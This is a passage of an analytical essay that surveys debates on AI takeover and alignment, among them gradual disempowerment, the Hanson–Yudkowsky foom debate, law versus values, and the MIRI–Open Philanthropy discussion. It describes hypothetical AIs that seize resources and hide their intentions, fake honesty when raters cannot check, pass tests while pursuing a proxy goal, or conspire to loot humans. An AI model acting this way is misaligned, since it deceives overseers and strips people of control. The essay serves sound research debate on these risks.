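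The date depends on people's earlier choices. If the country paid displaced workers to keep in practice, so that they could return for ten years instead of five, the last safe year would be year 18. That costs money, which rivals may not spend. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 8 per cent a year while the other holds back and grows by 2 per cent, the first is about 77 per cent larger after a decade. Christiano expected states that held back to fall behind in this way, both economically and militarily.

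After year 13, the country can still replace a bad AI system if it has a better one that it can trust. Correction then depends on AI, so the values of the available systems matter much more than they did in year 5.

### Would people let it happen?

The country in the example never fights back, and in *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this makes such scenarios implausible. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it, and sometimes change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. He also argues that people respond both to what AI does and to what they expect it to do, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

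He is right that a forecast which extends present trends for decades leaves out most of what makes history hard to predict. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and regulation, and they give reasons why each might weaken. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying, and a state with automated surveillance can break up a protest before it grows. A mass movement could stop the handover in year 4 of the example, but by year 14 it could not safely switch off the machines that feed its members. Expectations can also speed up automation, since a government that expects its rival to automate its army has a reason to do so first.

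Published guesses about the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* estimates that most biological humans would die out 10 to 80 years after a smooth takeoff, even if superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that such threats would cause huge numbers of deaths, and prefers narrower measures to the usual proposals. Nobody has a track record on this question, so the figures are better evidence of how much people disagree than of how large the risk is.

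### When every AI is faithful

The imaginary country gets into trouble even though every AI does what its owner wants. But an obedient AI is not necessarily a friendly one, so the example leaves open whether friendliness would be enough to prevent the trouble. A harder case is a world in which every person has an AI that is truly on their side.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that technical success would not solve the problem. One commenter replied that corrigible AI would solve it. By "corrigible", the commenter meant an AI that acts as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than like bearers carrying the user in a chair. The commenter argued that people with such AI would become more capable themselves and would have no separate agent to lose power to.

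One of the paper's authors replied under the same post that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective problems, though he was not certain. He asked readers to imagine several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might race to make binding threats, and the weaker ones might refuse any complicated deal for fear that it would ruin them later. He thinks the crux is whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and nobody has yet seen a situation that would settle this.

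Much also depends on how far keeping humans in charge weakens a group. Suppose two equally strong groups compete, and both have obedient AI. Group A asks its AI for as much power as possible, and group B asks for the same but insists that its people stay in control. If this requirement reduces B's strength relative to A by 1 per cent every week, B has about 59 per cent of A's strength after a year and 35 per cent after two. If B loses 1 per cent only once, it stays at 99 per cent.

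Pessimists expect the weekly loss, because people take days over decisions that AI can make in seconds. Optimists expect something closer to the one-time loss, since B's people could leave every daily decision to the AI and keep only the final say over what the resources are for. This arrangement works only if the AI still defers to people after years of deciding everything else, which is a much stricter requirement than following today's instructions.

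Ownership might protect people too. The interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested to David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, that if humans own all the AIs, the profits will go to humans and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. But the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example that Kulveit and colleagues take from another writer. Owners also rely on a state to enforce their claims, and someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can.

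If people do keep ownership, it may be only a few of them. Those few, firmly in control of obedient AI, could make life terrible for everyone else, but the event would not count as friendliness-needing because their own values would decide the outcome. The remedy would be to limit their power.

Kulveit and colleagues want work on institutions as well as on AI. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that can argue for people's interests as fast as their competitors can. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since anyone who evades them gains an advantage. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", the alignment of a whole society of people and machines. Mowshowitz doubts that people who can't agree to pause AI development will agree to restrict its use, which he considers much harder.

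How much friendly AI would help then depends on the institutions around it. Suppose that with weak institutions g1 is 0.2 and g0 is 0.1, because competition spoils the result whatever the AI's values. With strong institutions, g1 might be 0.8 and g0 0.2. The outcome gap is 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so successfully designing AI with good values is worth six times as much when institutions are strong. The commenter who trusts corrigible AI would reject the first pair of figures and put g1 near 0.8 in both cases, arguing that people with such help would repair their institutions.

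## The view that no AI will hold enough power for its values to decide

When Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in November 2008, Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

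Hanson expects rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply to him, quotes his forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will someday shift within roughly a decade to doubling every few months. But he expects many AIs, owners and customers to share in that growth, so that none of them decides the outcome.

### What gives one competitor a long lead

In a post called "Friendliness Factors", dated 16 November 2008, Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and to consider how far the best firm would beat the others. The wider the margin, the more reason each firm has to fear that this round of competition will be its last. His list of factors, which he extended at Yudkowsky's suggestion, has fifteen entries. These are the ones with the clearest effects:

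| Lengthens the winner's lead | Shortens it |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with unequal resources | Firms need inputs from each other, so suppliers gain when the winner does |
| Past wins make the next win easier (cumulative advantage) | Rivals can see and copy the leader's work (information leaks) |
| The first to arrive can cheaply seize and defend a resource | Shared standards make leaked information easier to use |
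| Competitors work longer or spend more before the results come in | Each competitor can adapt to its own niche |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices (lumpy design) | Antitrust action stops a few firms from winning too much |

Legal barriers to sharing, customers who all want the same product, and demand that is very sensitive to quality can also lengthen a lead. Adding competitors brings the second-best firm closer to the best but leaves the average firm further behind. Firms that own shares in each other mind less when another one wins and share more information.

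Lumpy design matters most for AI. In a toy model, each design choice is a coin toss and a firm's quality is the percentage of choices it gets right. With four choices, the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, so one firm can easily end up far ahead. With 400 choices, it is 2.5 points, so the firms end up close together.

Hanson saw a hopeful trend in history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards.

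Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's post used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. In Yudkowsky's sense, a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted that every factor on the list affects how much, and how soon, people need to worry about friendliness.

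The corrected version fits the distinction between the two gaps. The factors affect the outcome gap, because an AI with bad goals can do less harm when its rivals are nearly as strong, which raises g0. They don't affect the design gap, because they have no bearing on whether good values have to be designed.

Yudkowsky added a factor he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement. He thought recursivity, cumulative advantage and differences in design together explained why human brains took over the world and Douglas Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than a human team that builds its own tools.

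### Why Engelbart did not take over the world

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools which all help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. His main example was Engelbart, who he thought had come closer to this plan than anyone else he knew of, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world.

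In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and his skilled team used its tools to make better ones. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

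Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. A company that keeps everything to itself loses much of that help.

Yudkowsky largely agreed about why Engelbart failed, and illustrated it with two calculations. If Engelbart expected better word processing to make people 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing comes from struggling with a typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. And if a team produces only 1 per cent of the progress it relies on and gets the rest from outside, a 50 per cent boost to its own work would speed up its overall progress by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would be different because it would itself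 be a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that Engelbart had to leave to other people.

The example is strong evidence that tools which improve tools are not enough for a takeover, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could do the work of the whole community of toolmakers. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the outside economy one project could replace.

### How much one project could do alone

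Hanson thought futurists habitually exaggerate self-sufficiency. Many imagine space colonies that supply nearly all their own needs, though hardly anyone wants a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, which would be easier to build. Yudkowsky replied that full automation brings large gains, since a process that still needs people at some steps can't run at full speed. Hanson pointed out that a highly automated economy can still be highly specialised, with each group automating its own part and shipping the results to the others.

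Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how easily AIs could share knowledge. Yudkowsky expected AIs with different designs to form concepts so differently that each would find it easier to learn for itself than to borrow from the others. Hanson answered that researchers neglect compatibility because they want to publish papers, and that commercial software makers try much harder to follow common standards. If AIs improve mostly by adding knowledge and skills that can be shared, the whole industry may grow very fast without one project leaving the rest behind. To pull far ahead, a project needs large improvements to its AI's basic design that rivals cannot quickly copy.

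Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective. Hanson thought that was nowhere near enough, because he estimated that an initially unimportant AI would need about sixty doublings to take over. Yudkowsky thought the AI might spend some years reaching a critical point and would then need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to develop advanced nanotechnology, which would supply the rest of its power. By his estimate, twenty such insights could be enough. Neither could measure how many insights remained to be discovered.

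Today's language models learn much of what they know from text that millions of people wrote, which supports Hanson's emphasis on content. But a single company can put much of that knowledge into one model, so an AI that needed a large community to learn from won't necessarily depend on it later.

Hanson also worried that predictions of a single winner could help bring one about, because a race becomes a total war once a substantial group believes it is in one. He preferred arrangements like those in the board game Imperial, where players are bankers who may buy control of a hostile country instead of fighting it. Yudkowsky replied that expectations decide the result only when progress is moderately uneven, so that a leader pulls away if the others stop sharing. If progress is very smooth, nobody can dominate, and if it is very uneven, one discovery lets its owner take over even after years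 of sharing. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged with the very uneven cases. Hanson said he had not yet seen the argument for that, and that it would have to be very good to set AI apart from every earlier technology.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that a superintelligent AI could build its own economy from scratch, regardless of what the human economy looked like. Hanson replied in the comments that this assumes the AI is already far ahead, so it cannot explain why the AI's owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another commenter answered that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop training when a model reached them. Hanson's objection is a good one against the idea that an AI could start from nothing and get far ahead in a single weekend, but it depends on owners looking for the right signs and being willing to stop.

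### Law instead of shared values

AIs as a group may overtake people even if no single AI pulls ahead of the others. Yudkowsky called this a weak point in Hanson's case, because AIs that cared nothing for people would all gain by cutting slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson also expects AIs to become far more capable than people, but he relies on law to protect us.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares choosing what future robots will be like to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they look for low prices and safety from theft and violence, and they need not care much what their neighbours want from life. He argues that people could likewise live comfortably among vastly more capable robots that respected their property, especially if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. *Chalmers Reply #2* adds that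 older generations could use contracts to save for their later years and to pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. Hanson thinks enforcing such contracts would be much easier than proving that an AI, and every AI it goes on to build, will always have good values.

Property law does little for people who own nothing. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson accepts that if AI suddenly took most jobs, most people could starve without enough charity. He suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of assets that would rise in value if this happened, such as AI hardware, energy and land.

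Powerful AIs might obey a law that protects the weak for the same reasons people do. Hanson notes in the same essay that working adults could try to kill all retired people today and take their belongings. He thinks the main thing that prevents this is fear of punishment, along with the fear that a first successful grab would make a second one easier. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes two obstacles to such a grab that don't depend on the plotters having human feelings. Plotters have to win over a majority, weighted by power, before anyone they approach reports them. If they succeed, every member of the winning side has more reason to fear being in the next minority.

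How strong the second deterrent needs to be depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share h of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs take everything from people, their holdings rise from 1 − h to 1, but the conflicts that follow destroy a fraction p of the total, leaving them with 1 − p. The AIs therefore gain only if p is smaller than h. If people own half the world's wealth, the AIs gain even if the conflicts destroy 40 per cent of everything, whereas if people own 1 per cent, a loss of 2 per cent is enough to deter looting. On these assumptions, people are in most danger when they still own a great deal but can no longer defend it.

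Yudkowsky doubted that self-interest could keep the peace without help from human nature. He thought an economy of truly selfish people would collapse, or at least spend far more on policing itself, because people can't watch everyone who might betray them. Hanson agreed that selfish people would need to spend more on local cooperation, but thought that large-scale cooperation already depends on institutions. He thought AIs would need those institutions too, and would find it hard to exterminate humans without damaging the institutions. He also asked why anyone should assume that AIs would be entirely selfish unless someone designed them to be friendly.

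*Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies two situations in which this protection fails. One is when a single agent is more powerful than everyone else combined and so needs no allies. The other is when society has an obvious dividing line, because plotters can then guess who will join them without asking, and can treat the victims as a special case that sets no precedent. The line between humans and AIs is extremely clear, so the essay suggests blurring it by having many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and one set of laws for everyone.

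A commenter on an essay by Carlsmith thinks the line may matter less than it seems, because smart people could in principle gang up on everyone else but have never thought of themselves as one side. Another commenter replied that even if the AIs formed no coalition, the result might be much the same for us unless many of them were robustly aligned.

AIs might also harm people without breaking the law. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it. People would lose breathable air even though their property rights were intact, so they would need a say in the law as well as a guarantee that AIs obeyed it.

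The outcome gap then depends heavily on how reliable the law is. Suppose g1 is 0.95 and, if the AIs have bad values, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 while the law holds and 0.05 if it breaks down. If the law is certain to hold, the gap is 0.05. A 10 per cent chance of breakdown widens it to about 0.14, and a 50 per cent chance widens it to about 0.48.

The gap also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Hanson accepts that AIs may gradually acquire most of the world's wealth, leaving people comfortable but no longer in charge of civilisation. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that AIs that wanted what is good for us would in principle be far better for us than AIs that only traded with us. So even if law prevented a disaster, the outcome could be much better if the AIs were also friendly.

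### Would our descendants be any friendlier?

Hanson thinks people wrongly compare AI with a future in which human values stay much as they are. His April 2023 post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring a thousand years of cultural change. Our descendants would then have values very different from ours even if nobody built AI, and some of us might live long enough to come into conflict with them.

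He concedes that foom would bring faster change, and that a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of descendants to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he doubts that it matters much whether our successors come from "metal and math" or from parents. In his view, people who fear future AIs much more than future humans are "othering" the AIs, treating them as a hostile out-group because they are different.

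In 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson which good things he expected the future to contain if almost nobody in it valued them for their own sake. Yudkowsky said that if the answer was none, people should take almost any risk to prevent such a future. Hanson replied that he was describing the world he expected, not the one he wanted. He suggested he could accept some changes, such as brain emulations being only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them would live on.

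Carlsmith answers the comparison in the same essay, part of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He argues that if Hanson is right, and human values would drift until we would find the future worthless even after careful reflection, then we should try harder to influence the values of future people. Bad values in AI would still be just as bad.

Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that nearly any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad of the process that gave it its values. He thinks it more useful to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. Aristotle might have come to see that slavery was wrong, in which case preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that this kind of reasoning has driven most changes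 in values, so he can't use it to reassure anyone about future changes.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people will value. But he thinks Hanson moves too quickly from "AIs will fit into the human economy" to "AIs will have values like ours", and assumes too readily that the law will still restrain AIs once they have most of the hard power.

Carlsmith's answer shows that the drift of human values is no reassurance about AI. Comparing AI with human drift still helps in judging how much harm AI would add, because a world without AI would not preserve our values either. But the comparison does not narrow the outcome gap, which is the difference between the outcomes of good and bad values in AIs that already have power. A commenter under Hanson's post also observed that being outlived by strange descendants is very different from being killed by a machine.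 Hanson responds to that worry by asking how sure we are that fast-changing human descendants would never kill the generations before them.

### Caplan's four answers

Another economist, Bryan Caplan (2016), replied to Yudkowsky point by point. Yudkowsky had asked which of four claims Caplan denied:

1. AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI with almost any goal has reasons to seize resources and hide its intentions.
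3. AIs may gain ability very quickly, or end up far more capable than people.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

Caplan accepted the first two claims. He rejected the third because he thought Hanson had won the foom debate, and he said the fourth did not follow. He argued that no species is automatically nice, so the conclusion needs the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that premise plausible only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and that prospect scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

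The most damaging reply came from a commenter who noted that Caplan had already conceded that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to seize resources and deceive people. Someone could therefore build a dangerous AI by accident, with no malevolent government involved. Yudkowsky asked whether Caplan thought that a smarter-than-human AI with a pointless goal would be harmless, that AIs would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would give an AI such a goal except on purpose. Caplan rejected the third claim, which suggests that he accepts the second. If so, his confidence depends largely on Hanson's arguments about power.

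His comparison with governments also overlooks the restraint that human soldiers and officials put on a bad ruler, which AI could remove.

Caplan complained that Yudkowsky had spoken only of a "possibility", and wanted a probability with a date. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had good knowledge of when such AI would arrive, but that he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AI could match people on every ability that an hour's conversation can test.

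### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also doubt that AI will escape human control, but they rely more on how new technology spreads. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

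*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method, its use in products, and the spread of those products through society, each of which happens at its own pace. In slides about the essay, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. People then start using the editor to make simple apps, and may later change how they work to take full advantage of it. According to a summary of the essay, AI spreads through safety-critical work decades after it becomes technically capable, because institutions and regulations slow it down. A high exam score is evidence of progress in methods, but much weaker evidence that a product is useful. If this is right, AI could do very well in tests for years while people continued to make the important decisions.

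*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI normal. It also denies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, though it allows that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be right for other reasons.

The objection is sound, because slow adoption delays a loss of control but doesn't rule it out. If the imaginary country handed over 1 per cent of its essential work a year instead of 5, it could safely switch off its AI as late as year 45 instead of year 13. It would have 32 more years to notice the danger and decide to keep some of the work for people, but nothing would force it to do so.

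Electricity also spread gradually, and no modern country could now switch it off without disaster. People can live with that dependence because electricity has no goals of its own. The comparison with AI is reassuring only as long as people still decide what AI is used for.

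## The view that good values will come without a special research programme

Some people accept that AI will eventually make the important decisions, but expect developers to give it acceptable values as part of their ordinary work, because nobody wants to build a treacherous machine. A few also suspect that great intelligence tends to make an agent decent.

### Goertzel's answer to the "Scary Idea"

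Ben Goertzel had closer ties to the people he was criticising than most sceptics did. The Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, his project to build a general AI, and for a while he held the title of director of research at the institute. He wrote his 2010 post after commenters told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. The post also appeared on the website of IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology.

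He had found no careful argument that building advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably be fatal, so he put one together from four premises and answered each premise.

| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans | Plausible, but high intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
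| Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose them | Human values have always changed and take many forms, so they are fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it | Possible, but only after an AI has obviously matched a very intelligent human, and progress to that point will be gradual |
| A hard takeoff without a provably friendly design would very probably be fatal | He had no firm estimate, and expected experiments with early AI to show what the danger depends on |

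He complained that people kept treating a possible disaster as a likely one. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of a hard takeoff, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if one happens, should put the chance of disaster by this route at 25 per cent, which is frightening but well short of near-certainty.

His answer about fragility is the least convincing. Human values have changed a lot, but the people who held them have always had similar brains, needed one another, and lacked the power to impose a mistaken ideal on the whole world. An AI might differ in all three ways.

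Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof would rely on present-day physics, which may change, and would need an exact mathematical definition of "safe". He had sketched a design that might keep its original goals while it improved itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. If he is right, the design gap is narrow because v1 is low for the kind of design the Institute wanted, rather than because good values would come without a special research programme.

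He proposed to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and helpers for scientists, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. This plan works only if the early systems stay weak long enough for people to study them, so it depends more on his expectation of gradual progress than on his beliefs about values.

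In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated an AI that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it unlikely that such an AI would choose to change its goal. Goertzel suspected that nobody could build one. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would run partly on processes that serve no stated goal, and interacting with the world might lead it to abandon such a stupid goal. He admitted that neither he nor the Institute had a rigorous argument for their position. But an AI could abandon the Mickey Mouse goal and still not come to value human welfare.

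After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Goertzel returned to the premise about random minds in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argued that people will not pick a mind at random but will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He added that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that developers' existing influence over how language models behave suggests AI can learn values. The point about language models is much stronger, because mammals also nurse their young, and parental care alone could explain their compassion.

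In a later debate, published by Shapira as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone and said he expected very rapid improvement once AI reached the human level. He thought it might well converge on compassionate values even from a nasty start, but said he had tried and not quite managed to convince himself of this. His optimism therefore depends heavily on how people raise their AIs, and a careful upbringing is itself a kind of design. But he rejects the demand that theorists finish the design before anyone builds the AI.

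### Commercial pressure to learn what people want

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 debate about friendly AI. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. The other participants were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

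Steinhardt thought that developers would have good reason to solve part of the problem long before AI became superhuman. As people ask AI to do more complicated things, programmers can no longer write its goals by hand, so they need AI that can infer what people want from what they do. Researchers already had a simple version, in which a program observes an expert driver and assumes that the driver cares to some degree about a few known features, such as whether the road is smooth, bumpy or slippery. It then looks for the weight on each feature that would make the driver's choices sensible. If the driver regularly drives two extra minutes to avoid a mile of bumps, the program can infer that the driver minds a mile of bumps at least as much as a two-minute delay.

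Yudkowsky pointed out that someone had already told the program which roads were slippery. He would have been impressed if it had formed the idea of slipperiness itself. As a harder test, he imagined an AI that had never heard of video games watching someone play *Super Mario Bros.* It would have to notice that jumping on one creature and dodging another both helped the player survive, and conclude that the player wanted to survive. He expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden takeoff, so companies would not need to solve the hard part before then. When Steinhardt said there was a lot of incentive to get this right, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that still to be true in thirty years.

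Steinhardt has turned out to be closer to the truth. Commercial language models now handle abstract ideas such as survival and fairness easily, and their makers work hard to make them do what users mean. But these products have satisfied customers who can still go elsewhere, whereas Yudkowsky was asking about an AI that nobody can switch off.

### Ten thousand successful tests

In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky explains why he distrusts testing, using the example of an AI that makes people happy. Its programmers have watched it succeed 10,000 times. They don't know that its goal is to produce smiles and that making people happy is the only way it can do so.

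Bayes' rule shows why so many successes can teach the programmers so little. Suppose they begin by thinking that "happiness" and "smiles" are equally likely to be the AI's goal. While the AI is weak, both goals lead to the same behaviour in every test, so each success is exactly as likely under one as under the other:

odds after testing = (1 : 1) × (1 : 1)^10,000 = 1 : 1

The programmers have learned that the AI is competent, but not which of two goals it has. Then it becomes powerful enough to cover everything in tiny smiling faces. Doing so would satisfy one goal completely but not the other at all.

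Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between a happy person and a smiling face all along, and had achieved its goal both before and after the change. In his view, the programmers were the ones who had misunderstood. He was happy to rely on statistics where they applied, and after 1,000 good draws from a barrel he would trust the next draw from it to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. But he did not regard a superintelligence as another draw from the same barrel.

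Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, and that an AI unable to cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. This is a good reason to expect robust skills. But an AI that copes well with change will also find new ways to get smiles, so its robustness doesn't reveal its goal. More varied tests might reveal it. If the programmers offered the AI a drug that tightened people's facial muscles without improving their mood, it would probably use the drug if its goal was smiles, unless it guessed that the offer was a test.

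Amodei suggested that AIs that work at all might be more likely to be safe, because many potentially world-ending AIs would first make some crippling mistake about the world. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but not that every AI that works is safe. Suppose engineers try 100 designs, of which forty work, and ten of those forty would be safe if given great power. Throwing out the failures raises the share of safe designs from 10 to 25 per cent. That is a useful improvement, but on these figures three-quarters of the working designs are still dangerous.

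Yudkowsky argued that feedback corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will keep making bad predictions, and it can use the sound parts of its reasoning to find the error. If 10 per cent of its values are wrong, the other 90 per cent give it no reason to correct them, because "reality doesn't bite back". However, customers can complain about a commercial product. A company whose assistant insults or cheats people will lose business and retrain it, so ordinary engineering does correct the bad values that people notice while they still have the power to object.

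Steinhardt proposed turning mistakes about values into mistakes about facts. An AI could start with a rule to find out what people value and act on that, so that it could use evidence about people to correct its mistakes. Yudkowsky called such a rule a meta-utility function and said someone would have to build it in explicitly. He guessed that getting the rule right would be 10 per cent of the work, and the other 90 per cent would be building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

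Karnofsky questioned the assumption that anyone would give an AI a goal and let it act on its own. He expected many opportunities for testing first, perhaps with AI that recommends plans and leaves people to decide, as a mapping program does with routes. He considered friendliness an incredibly hard problem, so he wanted to wait for tools that would make it easier.

Yudkowsky feared that people would follow recommendations they did not understand. They might ask for the design of a facility to help cure malaria and get one that also contained the seed of a small new AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei answered that the AI could also print its forecasts, and that people would see how the future differed with and without this component. Yudkowsky worried that the explanations would be too long and strange to follow. But he said that if friendly AI proved much easier than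 he expected, it would be because people found it easier to make an AI's thinking transparent. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Critics of friendly AI research sometimes argue that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that if an AI does understand, people need only ask. Defenders of the research reply that "the genie knows, but doesn't care", meaning that an AI may understand people's wishes without being motivated to fulfil them. The cube-making AI, for example, could pass an ethics exam and still make cubes.

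It would not be enough to tell a simple AI to adopt good values once it was clever enough to understand them. The programmers would have to put that instruction into the AI at the start, in terms it could already use. If they described good values slightly wrongly, the AI could later understand exactly what they had meant and still pursue what they had written.

In 2013 Steinhardt accepted that a superintelligence could know what people want without caring about it. He expected it to have a concept of people's actual desires, as perhaps one of a thousand ideas it used to predict them, with nothing to connect that concept to its actions. Yudkowsky doubted that it would even form the concept. An AI that wanted to manipulate people would need to know that they feel losses more keenly than gains, but it would have no reason to work out what they would want without that bias.

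Language models changed this argument because they learn concepts such as honesty from human writing before anyone trains them to be honest. Developers can therefore refer to honesty in plain English instead of defining it in code. This removes much of the timing problem. It also counts against Yudkowsky's doubt, since a language model can readily discuss what someone might choose if they were less afraid of losing.

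Developers still have to connect the concept to what the model does. Suppose they reward answers that human raters judge to be honest. A model whose goal is to be honest and one whose goal is to seem honest will earn the same reward whenever the raters can spot a falsehood. The two will behave differently only when the raters can't. This is the smiling-faces problem again, with approval in place of smiles. A model that understands honesty better can also fake it more easily. Only experiments on trained models can show which goal training tends to produce.

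### Solving the problem when it appears

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, who were all optimistic that researchers would solve AI safety "by default". Shah summarised the conversations in the Alignment Newsletter.

Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90 per cent, even without extra work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. He expected problems to show up in advance, and AI researchers to fix them because nobody wants to build AI that works against them. He thought good values do have to be designed in, but that ordinary researchers would do this without a special movement urging them on. So v0 is high only if it includes the safety work that the industry will do anyway.

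He also doubted that future AI would consist of a single goal attached to a planner. The systems he knew looked more like collections of rules of thumb, and even humans, though intelligent, can be persuaded to pursue different goals. He guessed that an AI ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people could understand, and could help oversee stronger successors. He did not expect companies to race recklessly, because going a little faster would gain each of them only a little power while raising the risk of extinction.

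Much of this relies on gradual progress. Shah put the chance of doom at 70 per cent if AI improved in a sudden jump, though he was very unsure of that figure. Together with his estimate of 10 per cent for the total risk, this implies that he gave a jump at most about a 14 per cent chance (0.1 ÷ 0.7). Someone who shares the rest of his views but thinks a jump has a 50 per cent chance should put the total risk at 35 per cent or more.

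Shah thought the disagreement was probably about whether researchers would solve the problems or just patch them. One commenter saw a strong culture in machine learning of applying random fixes until something seems to work. Christiano similarly thought that machine learning researchers expect to try many things until one succeeds, while MIRI expects trial and error to produce solutions that only appear to succeed.

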